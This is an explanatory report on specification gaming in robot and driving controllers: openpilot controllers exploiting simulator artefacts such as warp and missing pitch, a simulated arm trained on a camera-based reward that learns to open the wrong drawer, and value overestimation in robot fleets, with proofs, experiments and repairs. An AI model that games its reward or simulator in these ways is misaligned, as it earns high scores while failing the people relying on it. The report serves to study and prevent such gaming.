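The controller with the smallest error on recorded drives failed most of the driving tests, so a company that selected by that error would have shipped the worst of the three. The driving tests ran in MetaDrive, a separate simulator built on computer graphics, so a controller couldn't pass them by measuring the artefacts of its own training simulator. The tests are good evidence that the two controllers trained in simulation had learned to recover, although they cover only steering.

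The usage figures come from about two months of real driving by 500 users. They show that people could use both controllers on ordinary roads while a conventional cruise-control system handled the speed. They are weaker evidence that the world model produced the better controller, since drivers decide when to switch the system on and the paper doesn't report that the two versions were assigned at random.

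### Acceleration without pitch

Comma.ai moved to the world model in stages. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the world model supplied the correct answers during training, but the video still came from the older simulator. In *openpilot 0.11* (2026), released on 17 March 2026 according to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot*, the world model generated the video as well. The new world model had 2 billion parameters and had learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving. The controller was a small network and, to the company's knowledge, the first robot controller shipped to customers after training entirely in a learned simulation.

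One aim was to improve how the controller chose its speed. Since November 2022, openpilot had offered an Experimental mode in which the learned controller decides when to accelerate and brake, including for traffic lights and bends. On motorways it tended to keep its starting speed, and could drive at 55 mph indefinitely on a long, empty road. *openpilot 0.11* attributes this to the old simulator's limited range, which made it hard to show the controller examples of speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed. If so, the problem was a gap in the training data rather than specification gaming.

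The engineers also found a flaw in their simulator that a controller could exploit. A real car's nose rises when it accelerates and dips when it brakes. The simulator took changes in position and orientation as input, not pedal movements, so it could show a car accelerating while its body stayed level. The engineers had already noticed that the controller learned to brake and accelerate only if they added a lot of random pitch (nose-up and nose-down movement). This fits the idea that pitch was a misleading cue, because randomising a cue makes it useless.

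The engineers then linked pitch to acceleration realistically and repeated a test in which the car starts at various speeds on an empty motorway and should settle at a suitable speed. It had done so in none of nine runs before the change, and did so in two of six afterwards. The company described this as much better performance, but there were few runs. If the change had made no difference and two of the fifteen runs had succeeded by luck, there would have been about a one in seven chance that both were among the last six. Four of those six still failed, so unrealistic pitch can't have been the only problem.

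A better image generator would not necessarily remove this kind of flaw. The world model that Goff and colleagues describe also takes positions and orientations as input, and a separate vehicle model calculates how the car moves. If the vehicle model leaves out pitch, the world model will render the unrealistic movement it is given.

### Faults in the fleet's own data

Openpilot has also driven badly for reasons unrelated to gaming. In 2017 it tended to drift to the right, and engineers knew about this for months before finding that heat was the cause. The system that calculated each car's true path for the training data relied partly on gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A gyroscope usually reads slightly above or below zero when it is still, and the device containing it corrected this error whenever it detected that it was at rest. Once the car set off, the device warmed up and the error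 changed, but the device was never still enough to correct it again.

The error changed with temperature in much the same way on every device. More data would therefore not have helped, because averaging many paths does not remove an error they all share. The engineers fixed the problem with a better method of estimating the car's movement.

In 2019 drivers using openpilot complained that their cars were leaving clearly marked lanes. Openpilot still steered by lane lines at the time, and it was detecting one down the middle of the lane. All the examples the engineers collected came from bright daylight. In the training data, they found that the labelling software had mistaken white reflections on the front of the bonnet for a road marking. Because the bonnet is always directly ahead of the camera, the software had reconstructed a line along the centre of the lane. The engineers corrected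 the software and retrained the driving model.

Another set of complaints, in October 2020, was about cars crossing the inner line on bends. All seemed to involve long, sweeping bends at night. The software that estimated the car's movement normally tracked fixed points in the scene, but on a dark road with a continuous painted line it tracked the edges of the patch lit by the headlights. That patch moves with the car, so the software placed the car's path too far towards the inside of the bend, and the controller learned to cut the corner.

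These complaints were useful because the company's own measurements could easily miss the faults. In 2017 comma.ai had no driving tests in simulation, and its only training metric was the error on recordings held back from training. If the same software labels both the training recordings and the held-back ones, a model that has learned the labelling error will score well. Drivers' reports didn't depend on the labelling software, and they gave engineers a condition to look for, such as sunshine or darkness.

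To someone in the driver's seat, a car that cuts corners because of bad labels may look much like one that has exploited its simulator. The controller that exploited its simulator was trained on the right answers but reached them through a cue that doesn't exist on the road. The corner-cutting controller was given wrong answers for some bends and learned them as intended. Both cases could be called misspecified objectives if the specification includes the training data, but they need different repairs. Hiding the headlight patch from the controller would not have corrected its labels, and relabelling the warped video would have left the warp visible.

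A model can also do well in testing and badly on the road because of an ordinary software bug. Some of comma.ai's cameras produced smaller images than the model expected, so the software had to fill in a border. In one case, the training software repeated the pixels at the edge, while the software in the car filled the border with zeros. The company made versions of this mistake four times. Feeding the same recording through both systems and comparing the inputs would reveal such a bug, but would not reveal that a model had learned to exploit its simulator's flaws.

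### Can a small controller exploit a large simulator?

*openpilot 0.11* argues that cheating should become less common because more computing power and data can make a learned simulator more realistic. It says that as long as the controller "is smaller than the simulator, it won't cheat". It appeals to the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so the agent has to rely on approximations.

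This is partly right. A small network can't memorise every quirk of a much larger one, and the cues that give away the answer should become fainter as images improve. Pan and colleagues also found that smaller networks gamed some flawed rewards less than larger ones did. But the amount of warp was a simple cue, and a controller needs very little capacity to detect one. The risk depends on whether the simulator has an error that is correlated with the right answer and easier to learn than the road.

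*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, treats the question mathematically. It adapts the definition of hackability from Skalse and colleagues by keeping the reward the same and changing how the world behaves. If $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are a policy's expected total rewards in the real world and in the simulator, the simulator is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

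$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) < J_{\text{sim}}(\pi').$$

In comma.ai's case, $\pi$ might be a controller that uses the image of the road to steer back on course, and $\pi'$ one that measures the warp instead. If measuring the warp gives a slightly more accurate correction in the simulator, $\pi'$ will score higher there, even though $\pi$ would drive better on a real road.

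The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's. On such a set, a simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or either the simulator or reality gives every policy the same score. This holds even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that hardly ever act at random.

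As with rewards, if a small change to a policy raises one score and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. The harder part of the proof shows that if no such change to any policy exists, the two scores must rank all policies identically.

Choosing from a short list of finished controllers doesn't guarantee safety either. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list of policies always has a useful, unhackable proxy reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition their proof needs to exclude an unusual special case, then gives a counterexample to the equivalent claim for simulators.

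None of this depends on whether the simulator is larger than the controller. Still, the theorem doesn't strictly refute comma.ai's claim. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a small network can't make every possible small change to its behaviour, so its available policies may not form the kind of set the theorem requires. The idea behind the proof still applies, because if some adjustment to a small network's parameters improves its simulated driving and worsens its real driving, the policies before and after that adjustment are an exploitable pair. The theorem doesn't establish whether training would find that pair.

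The researchers also ask how far ahead a policy can safely plan if small ranking errors don't matter. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and designers will tolerate a wrong ranking unless the simulator and reality each prefer a different policy by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap, over all situations and actions, between the simulator's probabilities for what happens next and the true ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). No wrong ranking will exceed the tolerance if the planning horizon is at most

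$$H = \frac{(1 + \varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1 - \varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

steps. (The horizon here is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each further step into the future counts for less.)

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps. Comma.ai's world model generates five frames per second for up to seven seconds, or 35 steps. As a rough comparison, a guarantee over that horizon with $\varepsilon = 1$ would need $\delta$ below about 0.0009.

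A world model that generates video is unlikely to meet that standard. If an ideal observer could always tell its next frame from a real one in even a single situation, $\delta$ would be 1 and the safe horizon only two steps. Comma.ai therefore has no mathematical guarantee, although a controller trained in the model could still drive well, because the formula covers the worst case and many visual errors don't affect driving. A good average score for image quality wouldn't provide a guarantee either, since that score can improve while an exploitable error remains.

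The world model also had at least one displacement error. When Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways move of half a metre, it generated a smaller one. Version 0.11 uses a technique that makes the generated images follow commands more closely. In 2024, Schäfer was more cautious than the 2026 claim. He expected a learned simulator to still have artifacts, though "less predictable" ones, and warned that long simulations could diverge from reality. It would be safer to test each new version for cheating, as comma.ai did when it switched distance-estimation algorithms.

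### Who chooses Experimental mode

As evidence that version 0.11 drives better, comma.ai reported that users of its nightly version, which gets changes before the general release, now preferred Experimental mode to conventional cruise control. Version 0.11 also had the highest share of driving in Experimental mode among all users whose cars support it.

People who have to sit through needless braking will probably switch the mode off, and their behaviour over many drives may be more informative than their survey answers. A rise in how often they switch it off from one version to the next is also more informative than a high rate in a single version.

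But drivers choose both the mode and the version. People who install a nightly version are likely to be enthusiasts who want to try new features. The share can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 nightly users drive in Experimental mode, and 30 of the others go back to the ordinary release. The share rises from 40% to 57%, although the controller is no better. Even a real change in preference might reflect comfort more than safety, since drivers easily notice a jerky stop but may never meet a situation where the controller fails dangerously.

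A fairer test would assign versions at random, or at least follow the same cars before and after an update. Comma.ai has done the second for a different question, comparing the same 71 devices before and after it improved the detection of phone use by drivers.

Usage shares are especially poor at revealing rare crashes. On 21 September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 30,000 comma.ai devices after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Two of the crashes killed three people in total. The regulator's early review suggested that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

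Nothing so far connects these crashes to specification gaming, or even to the learned control of speed. Openpilot's standard mode still used a conventional system to follow the car in front, and one of the fatal crashes happened in February 2026, before version 0.11 was released. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), the regulator also said that some of the cars, including at least one in a fatal crash, may have been running modified copies of the software.

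## A robot arm trained on a camera-based reward

Comma.ai's early controller exploited flaws in its training images, while a robot arm can exploit the mistakes of a reward model that scores its work from camera images. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such a model to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The arm opened the middle drawer more often as a result, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by about as much.

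### Reward models that watch video

A person can score a robot's attempts by hand, but one training run may take thousands of them. Engineers can write a formula instead, but it usually depends on facts such as how far a drawer has moved, which a simulator reports and an ordinary camera doesn't. Robot developers therefore want a model that can score any task from a video and a written instruction. (Fleets that retrain on their own work need a success signal of the same kind.)

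RoboReward and Robometer are two such models. Both are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (a neural network that takes images and text as input). Both are meant to work on new tasks without further training.

RoboReward is a model that scores a video of a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure by pairing successful videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot was relabelled as a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut some videos short. They then trained a real arm on the model's scores and ran 20 trials per task. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% after training on a person's scores. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel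 rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% after training on a person's scores.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates, at each frame of a video, how far the robot has got with its task and how likely it is to have completed it. The model learned from more than a million recordings, including many failures. It also learned by choosing the better of two videos, so nobody had to judge how far each failed attempt had got. On a real arm that had to lift a bowl out of a dish rack, 45 minutes of practice with the model's rewards raised success from 20% to 85%, and people only had to reset the scene.

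The makers of both models warn about false positives, which are failed attempts that a reward model scores as successes. Lee and colleagues point out that rewarding failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour. They give examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, which gave full marks to an arm that had left the drawer closed and to one that was still holding the monkey above the towel. The model also made the opposite error, giving 2 out of 5 to an arm that had opened the drawer.

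Liang and colleagues found this problem in RoboReward. During training on the bowl task, RoboReward produced 45 false positives and only 6 true ones, often giving full marks when the arm handled the wrong object. Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false ones. Liang and colleagues developed Robometer themselves, and they used RoboReward to score unfinished attempts although it was designed for finished ones. Still, the comparison suggested that Robometer had largely stopped rewarding the arm for handling the wrong object.

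### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested Robometer on a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The controller was a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a short series of movements. It had learned from demonstrations of the task, and no learned reward had played any part in its training. Each attempt had one of three outcomes:

- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
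- **Wrong-drawer failure:** the task fails, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
- **Other failure:** any other failed attempt. Most of these make little progress.

The researchers used the drawers' exact positions in the simulator to determine the outcomes. Robometer received only eight frames of video and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame.

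Each training run lasted 5,040 attempts. Five runs used Robometer's reward, and five control runs used true completion, meaning how far the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm. Both groups also had the same starting controller and training method, so a consistent difference between them must come from the reward. The researchers later added three runs with RoboReward and three with a reward that follows Robometer's published training recipe. That recipe rewards progress at every step and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6.

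The test used the same 512 simulated attempts for every controller. The starting controller succeeded in 17.2% of them and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
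| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 (2.5 to 8.9) | +11.1 (7.7 to 14.5) |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |

Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the control runs. The researchers repeated the experiment with three more runs per reward. Over all eight runs per reward, Robometer led to 8.3 points more wrong-drawer failures than the control, with an interval of 5.0 to 11.6.

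Robometer's success figure is also inflated because it includes some attempts that opened both drawers. Over the eight runs, successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points with Robometer and 10.8 points with true completion.

Whether the trained arm is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong drawer is than other failures. If it is no worse, Robometer helped. If each wrong drawer cancels out one success, the five Robometer runs left the owner 0.7 points worse off, while the control left the owner 12.3 points better off.

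This is specification gaming because the arm earned a high reward for opening a drawer that nobody had asked it to open, and the control runs show that the reward caused the increase. It isn't over-optimisation of the success rate by Wahi's test, because that rate kept rising along with the score.

### On a physical arm

The researchers then ran the controllers on a real robot arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training. They built the drawers and placed the cameras to match the simulation at full scale. In each of 120 rounds, they ran the starting controller, one trained on Robometer and one trained on true completion, in random order. The trained controllers came from three training runs per reward, and each was tested 40 times.

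| Controller | Trials | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap in wrong-drawer failures between the two trained groups was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 25.0. The size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers chose this comparison before the first trial, so they could not have picked it because its result looked striking.

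The evidence that success improved on the real arm is weaker. The rise of 6.7 points after Robometer training has an interval of −2.5 to 15.9, so it could be due to chance.

### Why both usual checks passed

Robometer passed the two checks that developers usually run on a reward model. It could tell successes from failures, and the success rate rose during training.

A common measure for the first check is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Pan and colleagues also used to score their detectors. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores .5. Robometer's AUROC on the starting controller's attempts was .850, but it was only .539 when successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures alone. The interval for that second figure includes .5, so Robometer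 could barely tell wrong-drawer failures from successes.

The overall figure is high because most failures were easy to recognise. The starting controller failed 424 times, and only 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer. Robometer's AUROC for successes against the other 352 was .914. The overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by the number of failures of each type:

$$\tfrac{72}{424} \times .539 + \tfrac{352}{424} \times .914 \approx .850.$$

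Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about .76.

Something similar happened in another experiment with a different starting controller and cabinet position. Across nearly 21,000 attempts, the overall AUROC was .813, but for distinguishing successes from wrong-drawer failures it was .372, which is worse than guessing. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 opened the wrong drawer.

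To find out why, Luo and colleagues rescored existing videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", almost every score fell close to zero, so Robometer's scores did reflect the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (.75) than those that had opened the top one (.60), so the scores did not reflect which drawer the instruction specified.

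These videos show what happened, unlike the clips of the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Robometer failed to connect the instruction to the drawer that moved.

It may also explain why Liang and colleagues saw no false positives. In their task, the wrong objects looked different from the bowl, whereas drawers in one cabinet differ mainly in position. Vision-language models are known to be weak at judging spatial relations. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but perhaps too few that showed the right action on a neighbouring object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

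The check on success rates failed for a simpler reason. It doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another, so if an arm used to miss the cabinet and now opens the wrong drawer, its success rate stays the same. The researchers compared each test attempt before and after training in five Robometer runs from the other starting controller. Of the attempts that had failed in some way other than opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

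In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues reported a correlation of .83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success rate after training on it. The drawer results are consistent with this, because success rose. But neither accuracy nor success rate shows what the robot does when it fails.

### How training reweights the outcomes

Robometer could cause this without scoring the wrong drawer higher than the right one. The starting controller's successes scored .64 on average and its wrong-drawer failures .61, but the average over all attempts was only .32, so opening either drawer scored much higher than the usual attempt.

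A standard formula shows how the two can rise together. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting controller, measured by KL divergence. As a simplification, suppose also that every attempt with outcome $i$ gets the same reward $r_i$. If $p_i$ is the share of attempts with that outcome before training and $q_i$ the share afterwards, training maximises

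$$\sum_i q_i r_i - \beta \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The shares must add up to 1, so at the best solution, moving a little from one outcome to another can't bring any gain. This means that $r_i - \beta \ln(q_i/p_i)$ has the same value for every outcome. Rearranging gives

$$q_i = \frac{p_i \, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j \, e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Training therefore multiplies each outcome's share by $e^{r_i/\beta}$ and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.

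The real starting shares were 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-drawer failures and 68.7% other failures. If, for example, these outcomes had invented scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers would be about 4.95, 4.06 and 1.49. After rescaling, the shares would be about 35%, 23% and 42%. Wrong-drawer failures would become much more common, even though they score lower than successes.

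An outcome's share grows if its multiplier is larger than the average multiplier. When the penalty is strong, the controller changes only a little and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so an outcome's share grows if its reward is above the average reward. In the example the average reward is 0.37, so the shares of successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow.

The results change as the penalty gets weaker. The table shows the percentages of successes, wrong-drawer failures and other failures, in that order. In the last column, wrong-drawer failures score 0.9, more than successes do.

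| $\beta$ | Wrong drawer scores 0.7 | Wrong drawer scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 / 14 / 69 | 17 / 14 / 69 |
| 0.5 | 35 / 23 / 42 | 31 / 31 / 38 |
| 0.2 | 59 / 29 / 12 | 39 / 53 / 8 |
| 0.1 | 76 / 23 / 1 | 31 / 69 / 0 |
| 0.05 | 90 / 10 / 0 | 14 / 86 / 0 |

If the camera-based reward scores successes highest, stronger optimisation eventually removes the wrong-drawer failures. If it scores wrong-drawer failures highest, the success rate rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, like the gold score in the language-model experiment by Gao and colleagues. A developer who watched only the success rate would see it improve at first in both cases.

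Success also fell in two runs of a more restricted form of training, which kept the controller fixed and only chose which of 24 noise patterns to feed it. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54, out of 64 attempts. In the other, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53, also out of 64.

The formula only approximates the main experiment, because it can only change how often the controller's existing behaviours occur, while training also creates new ones. Luo and colleagues applied it to the scores of the 512 starting attempts, choosing $\beta$ to match the rise in Robometer's score. It gave rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, compared with measured rises of 10.0 and 10.2 over the eight runs. It was much less accurate for another reward, giving a 33-point rise in success when the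 actual rise was 16.

The formula also implies that a weak starting controller is more at risk. If the controller already succeeded in 80% of attempts, with 10% in each category of failure, scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 would give an average reward of 0.73. Wrong-drawer failures, which score 0.7, would then be below average and become rarer.

### Predictions for a stacking task

To test whether their explanation could predict new results as well as fit known ones, the researchers made predictions for a different task. A simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or nearly the same red.

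The starting controller mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes usually swapped which one it stacked. Wrong stacks therefore replaced correct stacks rather than other failures, which made the score of a correct stack, not that of the average attempt, the relevant comparison for a wrong stack's score.

With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the lower position in the camera's view, whether they were the target or the decoy. Training should therefore increase wrong stacks only if the decoy was in the lower position. With a blue decoy, Robometer's scores depended more on which cube the arm had stacked. The researchers calculated that training with both decoys together would favour the target's position. Before training, they recorded a prediction and a statistical test for each arrangement, then did three training runs for each.

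| Target's position | Decoys used | Predicted increase in wrong stacks? | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Near-red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Lower | Near-red | No | 18% | 0% |
| Upper | Near-red and blue | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the arrangement where training on Robometer made wrong stacks more common, training on true success eliminated them, so the task itself wasn't the cause. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%, so whether the reward model helped or harmed depended on where each cube lay.

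### A check before training

These results suggest a way to test a reward model on a particular controller before any training:

1. Run the starting controller once on a set of test attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

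The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, few enough for a person to label the videos by hand if there were no simulator. One training run took 5,040. The check was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. On videos of the real arm, Robometer's average score was .59 for the starting controller's wrong-drawer failures, .34 for its successes and .10 for all attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

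The check requires developers to know which kind of failure to look for, and it can't detect an exploit that the starting controller never shows, because that exploit won't appear in the sample. Developers also have to know which attempts a failure would replace. In the stacking arrangement with the target in the lower position, wrong stacks scored .52 and the average attempt scored .34, so comparing the two, as in the drawer task, would have given a false alarm. The right comparison was with correct stacks, which scored .73.

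If a reward fails the check, training more gently doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-drawer failures kept increasing as the controller moved further from its starting point. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" doesn't help either, because Robometer's scores don't reflect the difference between the drawers. The subtraction ranked most wrong-drawer failures above successes.

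### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues fixed the reward by changing the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position and rendered the eight frames again. If the arm had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer unmoved, so the attempt received little reward.

In three drawer runs with this reward, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, almost the same changes as with true completion as the reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused trouble, wrong stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired controllers opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer controllers. This comparison is slightly less secure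 because the repaired controllers ran after the other trials.

The researchers also tested rendering the frames again without moving anything back. This still led to more wrong-object failures, so the new images alone did not fix the problem. In another test, they gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. But the starting controller had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and after training with this rule only 25 of 512 attempts succeeded.

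The repair needs no labelled outcomes, but it needs a simulator that can put objects back, so it can't be applied directly to videos from real robots. It also hides side effects. If an arm opened the right drawer but knocked over a vase, it would lose no reward, because the vase would be upright again in the new images.

Another option is to train a small classifier to recognise success in the specific task. When a classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer attempts provided the reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures didn't increase. This method doesn't require rendering anything again, but developers would need new labels for each task, which is the work a general reward model is meant to save.

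### How far the result extends

The main experiments cover two simulated tasks, and only the drawer task was repeated on hardware, using one type of arm. All the training took place in simulation. Each controller was built for a single task, unlike the general-purpose robot models that many developers now adapt.

The drawer task made this failure more likely, because the upper drawer was already partly open and the starting controller was weak and often pulled it. The rise of about ten points is therefore not an estimate for other tasks. In the restricted form of training, wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 runs. None of the six drawer runs that used LIV, an older reward model, showed an increase.

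Some evidence points the other way. Liang and colleagues trained a real arm directly on Robometer's rewards and report that it learned not to collide with things or move the wrong object. They measured its success rate but did not publish how many times it moved the wrong object before and after training.

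## Robot fleets that retrain on their own work

The drawer experiments used a simulator for training and a real arm only for testing. Some developers instead train on the robots' real work, so each attempt can change the next version of the controller. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that this loop depends on a check that reliably judges success or failure. Many systems also need an estimate of which actions led to success. Both the check and the estimate are proxies, and training can over-optimise either.

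### One loop in detail

The 16 robots that Wang and colleagues trained in *Learning while Deploying* shared one controller. It was a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking or tidying grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other four (making tea, juice and cocktails, and packing shoes) took three to five minutes each. The loop worked as follows:

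1. The researchers trained the controller to imitate 337 hours of human demonstrations. They kept a frozen copy of this version as the reference policy.
2. They continued with reinforcement learning on about 650 hours of recordings. These included the demonstrations, attempts by older controllers, and sessions in which a person deliberately explored ways to fail. About a third of the material showed failures.
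3. They installed the controller on the robots. Each attempt ended in success, failure or a timeout, and only success earned a reward.
4. A person could take over when an attempt seemed to need correction. The system stored the person's actions alongside the robot's own and applied the same final reward.
5. A central computer trained on roughly equal amounts of old and new data, and sent the robots an updated controller every 50 training steps.

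The live phase lasted four hours and produced about 60 hours of robot time. The average score was 76% after imitation, 88% after training on the old recordings and 95% after the live phase.

Wang and colleagues don't specify whether a person or a program judged each attempt's success during training. In the final tests, trained evaluators scored the robots using fixed rules.

The 95% combines two kinds of score, so it isn't the share of jobs that the robots completed. Evaluators marked each attempt at the grocery tasks as a pass or a fail, and the average was 99%. For the longer tasks, they scored each step 1 for success without help, 0.5 for a minor flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure, and the average was 91%. Under this system, a five-step job scores 90% if the robot needs a second try at one step, and 80% if it completes every step except the last. The average for the longer tasks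 therefore doesn't measure how often a customer would have received a drink.

### Why a value estimate invites over-optimisation

A reward at the end of a four-minute task doesn't show which movements earned it. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a value model alongside the controller. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts well afterwards. The basic form of this method, called Q-learning, trains the estimate towards

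$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The estimate for one action thus depends on the highest estimate for the next action, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be one that is too high.

Suppose a robot can grip a cup in five ways, each of which leads to success half the time. Every true value is 0.5. Suppose also that each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the others. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of them is 0.6 unless all five are too low, which happens once in 32 times. The average of the highest estimate is therefore

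$$\tfrac{31}{32} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{32} \times 0.4 \approx 0.594.$$

With only two grips the average would be 0.55, so more options make the problem worse. The error also builds up, because the target for the previous action includes it. If five decisions in a row each add an error of about 0.094, the first estimate will be about 0.97 for a task that succeeds half the time.

If a robot tries an overrated grip, the grip will fail as often as the others, and further training can correct the value model's estimate. Recordings can't correct the estimate for an action that nobody tried. For example, if all the recorded grips are slow ones around the body of the cup, the value model may overrate a fast grip at the rim. A controller trained to maximise the estimate will favour actions that the model overrates. This is over-optimisation of a learned proxy, as in the language-model experiment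 by Gao and colleagues, but it can happen even when every success label is correct.

### Two ways to limit the damage

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine proposed implicit Q-learning in 2021. It doesn't search for the highest estimate among all possible actions. Instead, it gives each situation a value $V(s)$ based on the actions in the recordings, with more weight on the better ones. If $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ for a recorded action, the method chooses $V$ to minimise the average of

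$$|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if the action is worse than $V$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average. At $\tau = 0.9$, the method gives nine times as much weight to errors on actions better than $V$ as to errors on actions worse than it.

For example, if four recorded actions have estimated values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their average is 0.5, but $\tau = 0.9$ gives $V = 0.7$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 0.8, the value of the best recorded action. The training target becomes $r + \gamma V(s')$, so an absurd estimate for an untried action no longer spreads to earlier decisions, though errors in the estimates for recorded actions still can.

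Wang and colleagues adapted this method. Their value model predicts the whole range of values among the recorded actions, and the target uses a quantile of that range, such as the value that 60% of the actions don't exceed. They use a lower quantile when the predicted range is wide, so the target is more cautious where the model is uncertain. They also trained two estimates of $Q$ and used the lower one. This errs on the side of caution, since the lower of two independent estimates for the same grip in the cup example averages 0.45. With the original formula for $V$, the average score after the live phase was 88% instead of 95%, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing overestimation.

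Implicit Q-learning protects the value estimates, but the controller could still move towards actions that the value model overrates. Wang and colleagues therefore also kept it close to the reference policy. Their method aims for

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

which has the same form as the reweighting of outcomes in the drawer experiment. They set $\lambda = 2$. If the controller matched this formula exactly, an action valued at 1 would gain on an action valued at 0 by a factor of only $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. An overrated action that the reference policy takes once in a thousand times would stay rare. Small changes can still add up, because the robot chooses a new sequence of movements about once a second. But the reference policy stayed fixed throughout, so the limit did not move with each update.

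Neither measure makes the success label more accurate. If a pour that spills tea is still labelled a success, the value model may predict the label perfectly, but training won't discourage spilling. It will encourage careless pouring if that makes a success label more likely.

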